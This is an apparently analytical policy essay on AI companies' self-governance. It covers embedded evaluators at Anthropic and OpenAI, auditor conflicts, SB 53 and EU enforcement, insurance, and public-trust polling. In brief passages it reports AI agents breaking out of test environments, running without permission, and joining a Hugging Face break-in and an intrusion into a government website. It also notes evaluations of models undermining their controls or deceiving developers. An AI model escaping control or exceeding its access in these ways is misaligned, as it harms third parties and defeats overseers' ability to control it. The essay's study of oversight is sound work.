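| Transluce, at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and some internal tests | Transluce | Non-public information; all results on unreleased models |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding. But access alone is not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites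 Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who considers expertise and repeatable tests important too.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approved the Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" that of employees. Under the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

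Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because assessors who can speak only to approved colleagues don't have the access of an employee.

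Some of OpenAI's terms are better than the criticism suggests. Apollo Research can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will tell readers what access it asked for and did not get, and it will give an uncut report to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee.

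Each of the four is studying a particular danger or method, and none is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its framework as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI's researchers. These studies may well find more serious problems than a compliance review would, but they can't replace one, because a company could have honest assessors studying deceptive models while its staff skipped the security measures it had promised.

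Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. The criticism of METR's authority is more serious, because METR could replace an employee with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't stop Anthropic from ending its access after a damaging report, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

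### What the assessors have found so far

Of the outside evaluators, METR has published the most. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. It expected them to get much better at this within months. Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR's general warning was accurate but did not prevent the break-in, and METR had no power to require stronger safeguards.

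Reviews have had some effect on what companies publish. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second reflected changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text (METR, 2026). A company has good reason to write its public report carefully if it knows an expert will compare it with the company's private evidence.

In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. A doubling is part of the company's own warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic also thought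 its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement was true, but it made the company sound further from its threshold than it was.

METR then investigated from inside the company. Most of the METR staff involved judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the removed details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive, since helping others speed up AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

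METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that list, readers might have assumed the published evidence was all there was. Disclosure would be fuller still if a public authority, or a second evaluator with no ties to METR, could read the complete report.

### When the company pays its own auditor

Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its newest models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture's deployment of Anthropic's coding tool is the largest. Accenture therefore risks losing both a client and an important supplier if it criticises Anthropic too harshly. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better, but said that neither exists yet.

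*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) used an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, to test how much this kind of conflict matters. Plants there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

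Under the old system, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit when their pollution was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. The researchers assigned plants at random, so a selection effect cannot explain the difference. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

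In Gujarat, someone else could check an auditor's reading by measuring the smoke from the chimney again. Few AI risks can be checked so simply, so a biased AI auditor would be harder to catch. On the other hand, a firm like Accenture has a global reputation to protect, and Homewood and colleagues note that reputation can discourage auditors from being lenient. But reputation did not prevent the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, in 2002 after the Enron scandal. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

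After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. The companies could adopt a simple version of the Gujarat reform now by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors. The White House accord lets each company hire its own auditors.

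### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Legislators can let companies write their own safety rules and punish those that break them. California did this in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

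SB 53 fixes two weaknesses of the voluntary system. A company can no longer legally release a frontier model and publish its report weeks later, or reword its framework without disclosing the change. It can still weaken the framework if it gives a reason.

Its incident reporting rules have a larger gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise the risk of catastrophe. It might not cover an incident like the Australian case, in which an AI agent broke into a foreign government's website but hurt nobody.

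The European Union sets duties in the AI Act and uses its code of practice to spell out how to meet them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

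The size of the fines matters a good deal. Suppose each week of delay would cost Larkfield $20 million in sales. Skipping a promised week of tests would then leave it better off even if it were certain to pay California's maximum fine for one violation. A company with the same sales at stake and worldwide sales of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million. It would expect to gain on average from skipping the tests only if it thought the chance of the full fine was below one in thirty.

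*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California's law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A court could count each skipped test as a separate violation, so the state might be able to seek a larger total penalty.

Older consumer laws can also give a promise legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers, including one that breaks its own published policy. It usually starts by ordering the company to stop, and large fines follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

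DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case because it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The FTC could bring a similar case against a developer that falsely claimed to test every model for two weeks, but it would have a much harder time proving that a claim to "take safety seriously" was false.

### Enforcement so far

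Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a developer under these frontier AI rules by early December 2026. An early dispute shows how hard it could be to prove a violation. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and it called the wording, which it had written itself, ambiguous.

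On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a more serious event, the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim.

The word "foreseeable" could make OpenAI's own documents important evidence. A framework that describes a danger, or an evaluator's report that warns of it, may help a plaintiff show that a company knew about the risk. METR's spring report, in which OpenAI took part, is the kind of document a lawyer would look for. Homewood and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a court may find a company negligent if an outside review shows that it knew of a possible harm and did too little.

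### Do penalties make companies promise less?

As the example of Larkfield and Tarnbrook showed, a company under pressure from a rival has more reason to keep an expensive promise if it would be penalized for breaking it.

The argument against legal penalties is that a company can avoid them by making vaguer promises. Larkfield may owe a fine if it promises two weeks of tests and finishes in twelve days, but it probably won't if it promises only "appropriate" tests. A law that punishes only broken promises therefore puts the company with the most ambitious promises at the greatest risk of a fine, and a company with an empty framework at almost none.

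Some evidence since SB 53 supports this worry. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law required. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Separating the two documents meant Anthropic could remain ambitious in one while limiting what it had to defend in court. That may be sensible, but it also gives the state less power over the company's boldest promises.

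The timing does not prove that the law caused the change. Anthropic attributed it to the lack of matching commitments from competitors. Google and OpenAI had both added clauses about competitors to their frameworks in early 2025, before California passed SB 53, so companies were already weakening their promises when they faced no fines.

Some evidence points the other way, but it is no stronger. Meta published a fuller framework, which raised its score in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades. The new law may have been part of the reason, but so may Meta's low grade the previous December. Nobody seems to have compared the wording of all the frameworks before and after January 2026. This would be fairly easy, since the old versions are public and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has already scored twelve of them. Companies outside California's rules could serve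 as a rough comparison group.

The best remedy for weak promises is to set a minimum that companies cannot lower. SB 53 sets one for publication and reporting but lets companies choose their own danger thresholds. The EU code goes further, because signatories must cover four named risks and normally bring in independent evaluators. Words such as "sufficiently robust" would still need interpretation, but regulators would interpret them as well as the company.

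### Australia's six duties

Australia is considering a broader set of minimum requirements. In 2024 its government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and it dropped the plan in December 2025. After the breach of its Medicare data portal, it changed course. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists what the government proposed on 10 November. Frontier developers would have to:

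- keep models secure during development and use;
- manage serious risks from them;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- follow standards that the government updates as the technology changes.

A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", but the government has not said how large they would be or given a date for the legislation. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. One is to consider a fixed deadline for reporting AI safety incidents. Another is to examine a crime of failing to prevent harm, which might make a company liable if it had not taken proper precautions.

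Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, had already made the main economic case against AI-specific rules. In 2025 it estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and it urged the government to pause the earlier guardrails until it had checked whether existing laws were enough. The Commission's argument covered a wider range of AI systems, and the Medicare breach has since exposed at least one gap in those laws. But the government has not published an estimate of the new duties' cost.

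Developers could also keep their best models out of Australia, a market of fewer than 30 million people. In 2024, Meta withheld some models from the EU and complained of unpredictable regulation. The risk is smaller if Australia asks for documents that companies already write for California and the EU, and larger if each country demands its own tests. Independent evaluation would be the most valuable of the six duties, because a company could not end it after an unwelcome report.

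### Insurance

An insurer can encourage safety without a regulator catching anyone. Suppose a company called Larkfield has $2 billion in assets and each year runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but Larkfield can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $2 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce Larkfield's expected loss by only $1 million a year, although it would reduce the expected harm to the public by $50 million.

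If the law made Larkfield insure against the first $50 billion of harm, a fair premium would be $50 million. Larkfield would then buy the safeguard, because it would cut the premium by $25 million.

This works only if the insurer notices the safeguard and adjusts the price. Trout warns that it can fail because insured companies may take less care when someone else will pay, and insurers may charge too little to win customers or settle for box-ticking. His proposal for compulsory catastrophe insurance would therefore bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Otherwise Larkfield could set up an insurance company, charge itself a low premium and be no safer than before.

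## Does self-governance build public trust?

AI companies have gained little public trust from three years of pledges. Most Americans distrust the people who run these companies and want stricter government rules for AI. Polls from the weeks after the White House accord of September 2026 show no sign that the accord changed their minds.

It is hard to tell whether better self-governance would earn more trust, partly because surveys often don't separate trust in AI systems, trust in the companies and support for self-regulation. Someone may trust a chatbot to summarise a contract but distrust its developer, and still want the developer to help write the rules because its engineers understand the product.

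### Trust in AI systems

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study, but the university's researchers ran it independently.

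Fifty-four per cent of respondents were wary of trusting AI systems, yet 72 per cent accepted their use and 66 per cent used them regularly. People evidently use products they don't fully trust, so a company can't treat its sales as proof of public confidence. Respondents trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety or its effect on society. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39 per cent) than in emerging ones (57 per cent).

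Gillespie and colleagues then modelled what goes along with trust. A larger number means a stronger link:

| What people believe | Link with trust in AI systems |
|---|---|
| Current laws are enough, and organisations will use AI in the public's interest | 0.62 |
| AI will bring benefits | 0.23 |
| They understand AI and can use it | 0.11 |
| AI carries risks | −0.08 |

The top row is weaker evidence that good safeguards create trust than supporters of self-governance might think. The survey recorded all these beliefs at one time, and people who already trust AI may assume that somebody is looking after it. The row also includes confidence in the companies, which is very close to the trust it is meant to explain. And it combines laws with companies' conduct, so it can't isolate the effect of a voluntary pledge.

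People's beliefs about safeguards may also depend little on the safeguards themselves. Sixty-nine per cent of high earners in the survey thought existing AI regulation was sufficient, compared with 28 per cent of low earners, although the same laws cover both groups in any one country. Gillespie and colleagues also report that opinions on whether regulation is adequate have changed little over time. Their previous survey was in 2022, before the White House and Seoul commitments, so those pledges, which most respondents had probably never heard of, don't seem to have reassured many people.

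### Trust in the companies

Americans trust the leaders of AI companies much less than people worldwide trust the technology. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3 per cent of adults had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent had "not so much" and 45 per cent had none. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a sample of 1,202 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Quinnipiac finished its interviews two days before the accord.

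A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the week before measured views of AI companies' conduct instead of trust. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

In November, after the accord, the Pew Research Center found that 33 per cent of American adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interest, less than for any other group it asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). This is higher than Quinnipiac's 24 per cent, but it doesn't mean that trust rose after the accord, because Pew asked about the whole technology industry and used different wording.

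### Support for letting companies regulate themselves

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to measuring support for self-regulation. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked Americans in early October to choose the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Forty-eight per cent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33 per cent chose a new federal agency, 21 per cent chose AI companies and 21 per cent chose an international organisation. Seventeen per cent trusted none of the options.

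The 21 per cent overstates support for pure self-regulation, because someone who chose the companies could also choose a federal agency to supervise them. Wording also affects how popular the alternatives look. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. That is more than twice the share who chose an agency in Navigator's poll, where independent experts were another option.

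People may accept some role for companies in governing AI. In the 47-country survey, 71 per cent expected co-regulation by government and industry, 69 per cent expected regulation by national governments, and 76 per cent expected international laws. In a 2025 survey of about 3,500 people in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

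The accord did not noticeably reduce the demand for regulation:

| Fieldwork in 2026 | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos | 73% worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down |
| *29 September* | | *Six companies sign the accord* |
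| 30 September–5 October | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters want stricter government regulation |
| Early October | Navigator Research | 66% want more regulation and 12% want less |
| November | Pew | 33% have confidence in technology leaders |

The October Reuters/Ipsos figures come from 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the poll. Because the pollsters asked different questions, the table can't show whether the accord shifted opinion by a few points. But Navigator repeated one question, and the share wanting more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. A rise over ten months could hide a small fall in the last week, but not a large one. None of these results concerns the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although OpenAI confirmed the talks about it before any of this fieldwork began.

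Opinions of President Trump's handling of AI are a poor substitute for opinions of the accord. *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a November Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 56 per cent of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26 per cent approved. Those voters may have been judging his views on data centres, or his party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told another pollster it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few of them are likely to find a voluntary agreement sufficient.

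The accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor, which is close to what the public wants. But the 86 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll supported independent standards, and the accord's auditors will check each company against that company's own controls. Voters who learned of this difference might think less of the accord, or they might be glad to have any audit at all.

### What labels and certificates do

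Researchers have run experiments to test whether a safeguard creates trust, since surveys like these can't establish that. They show a certificate to some people and not to others, and the results so far are mixed.

One of the clearer positive results comes from *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), for which Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about a label certifying that an AI system had passed an audit. The label significantly increased both trust and willingness to use AI, and the effect was larger when the stakes for the user were higher.

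A year later, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found no evidence that certification increased trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews both results, notes that research on security seals for online shops was just as inconsistent. One early study found that the seals did not increase trust, but the same researchers later reported that the seals worked well.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports an experiment in which 520 people imagined inheriting money and decided how much of it to hand over to an adviser. Some had an ordinary robo-adviser, some had one that an agency had certified, and some had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. A control group had a certified human adviser. The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the adviser. The median amount handed over was €65,000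 with the proof and €50,000 without it, but that difference may be due to chance.

Participants then learned whether their investment had made or lost money. This changed their trust far more than the certificate or the proof had, even though one result is weak evidence of an investment adviser's quality.

Companies could gain a little goodwill just by calling their AI "trustworthy". *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI for cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The choice of word did not significantly change how they judged particular driving scenarios. But those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and were more inclined to see it as benevolent, even though the word told them nothing more about the car.

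One proposed explanation for the mixed results is a "tipping point", beyond which a label adds nothing. According to the robo-adviser paper, labels help systems that people do not yet trust much and make no difference to those they already trust. But *Bridging the Communication Gap* says labels help moderately trustworthy systems most and do little at either extreme. Almost any result fits the theory unless researchers predict in advance which systems a label will help. A simpler explanation may be that people ignored labels they didn't recognise, which is how the robo-adviser paper interprets a failed experiment from 2008.

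The experiments provide little evidence on whether the certifier's identity affects trust. The robo-adviser study described its certifier only as a reliable agency, and Scharowski and colleagues did not compare a government label with an industry one. Navigator's respondents preferred independent experts to AI companies by more than two to one, which suggests that identity could matter a lot. But they were choosing a regulator from a list, whereas someone installing an app may not notice who issued the certificate. The practical question for AI developers is whether people trust an auditor less when the company pays it than when someone else appoints it, and an inexpensive experiment could test this.

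All these experiments also dealt with a particular product. A safety framework covers dangers such as a stranger using a model to build a weapon, and the person reading the label cannot avoid that risk by choosing a different chatbot.

### Does trust follow performance?

If trust followed performance, companies with better safety practices would be more trusted. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had graded three of the executives' companies the month before, so comparing the two gives a rough check.

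| Executive | Young adults who don't trust him | His company's safety score, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 69% | 2.28 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 70% | 0.65 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 71% | 1.32 |

OpenAI scored more than three times as high as xAI, but distrust of Altman was only one point lower than distrust of Musk. Three famous men are a tiny sample, and young people may dislike them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. But the poll gives no evidence that OpenAI's better practices earned Altman any extra trust. Only 35 per cent trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the most trusted of the nine.

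The chemical industry had the same difficulty. According to industry figures in King and Lenox, favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company could therefore do little to improve its own reputation, which is partly why the industry created Responsible Care in 1989.

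Public opinion of the chemical industry did not recover quickly. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* cites a 1993 account of polls in which many Americans believed they "would be far better off without the chemical industry at all". Responsible Care was then about four years old. The programme might have kept opinion from falling further, but a proper test would require repeating the industry's original question through the 1990s. Because the programme did not reduce members' pollution, a recovery in opinion would not have been good evidence that trust follows performance, and might have been due to the advertising instead.

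In 2000 the association's board decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance, which could have helped people tell the companies apart. Because the board planned to share it only with members, the ranking might embarrass a poor performer in front of its peers but couldn't help the public decide which company deserved more trust.

Nash contrasts chemical companies with drug makers, whose products are also chemicals. A 1998 study estimated that side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 Americans a year, yet the public thought much better of drug makers. Nash argues that this is because patients feel the benefits themselves, while chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers. People who see benefits in AI may likewise be more forgiving of its harms. In the 47-country survey, trust was more strongly linked to expected benefits than to perceived risks. However,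 people who use AI often may still want it regulated more. Among frequent users in Navigator's poll, 40 per cent were more hopeful than anxious, but 62 per cent wanted more regulation.

Visible failures seem to get people's attention. Navigator found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 11 per cent in August 2026 to 21 per cent in October, after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments. The election campaign and arguments over data centres may explain some of the rise.

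If people judge AI developers mainly by visible events, as the investors in the robo-adviser experiment did, their trust will be a poor guide to severe risks, because a careless company can go years without a disaster.

### Does a pledge buy confidence it has not earned?

How much confidence a pledge deserves depends on who signs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 developers are careful and 50 are careless. If 45 of the careful ones and 30 of the careless ones sign, the chance that a given signatory is careful is

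45 ÷ (45 + 30) = 60 per cent

which is only a little better than the 50 per cent for developers in general. If an auditor then expels four out of five careless signatories, 6 of them remain and the chance rises to 45 ÷ 51, or about 88 per cent. But if the careless companies are keener to join, so that 45 of them sign and only 30 careful ones do, a signature should make people trust a company less. Dirtier companies did tend to join Responsible Care.

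Nash ranks industry codes roughly by how far to trust them. At the bottom, companies only declare their commitment. Codes further up require them to adopt a policy, set targets and have their performance audited, and the most trustworthy codes also require them to publish the results. The Dumfries House Principles are at or near the bottom. The White House accord requires audits but does not require companies to publish the results, so the public will not see the audits, which are the part of the accord that most deserves its confidence.

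Critics worry most that a weak pledge will reduce support for a law, and experiments on environmental policy support this concern. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) found that hearing about relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less keen on stricter government regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reported a similar effect on the Swiss public.

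The AI polls don't show this happening among the American public, perhaps because the accord lacks some large developers, or because a pledge can't reassure people who have never heard of it. Officials have certainly heard of the accord, in which Claims Journal describes the companies as agreeing to voluntary measures "in lieu of new federal rules". A pledge could therefore delay a law that most voters want by giving politicians a reason to wait. But the Trump administration was already reluctant to regulate AI, so it might have waited anyway.

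Defenders of pledges reply that a public promise gives critics a standard to hold a company to. Researchers scored the White House signatories against their commitments, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Without these documents, critics could have objected to the companies' conduct but could not have compared it with what the companies had promised.

But companies can cite the same documents to defend themselves after an accident. King and Lenox point out that this defence works only while outsiders can't see how the company behaved. The reply is therefore much more convincing for promises that outsiders can check than for vague ones.

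None of the experiments described here tested how an AI company's pledge affects both trust and support for a law. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups. Three would hear about a pledge, either with no auditor, with an auditor that the company pays, or with an auditor that a public body appoints. The fourth would hear nothing. If researchers later told half of each pledge group that the company had broken its promise, they could also see whether people trust a company less after a broken pledge than if it had never made one. To find out whether trust follows performance outside the laboratory, pollsters would need to ask about each developer by name every year and compare the answers with its record of keeping commitments.
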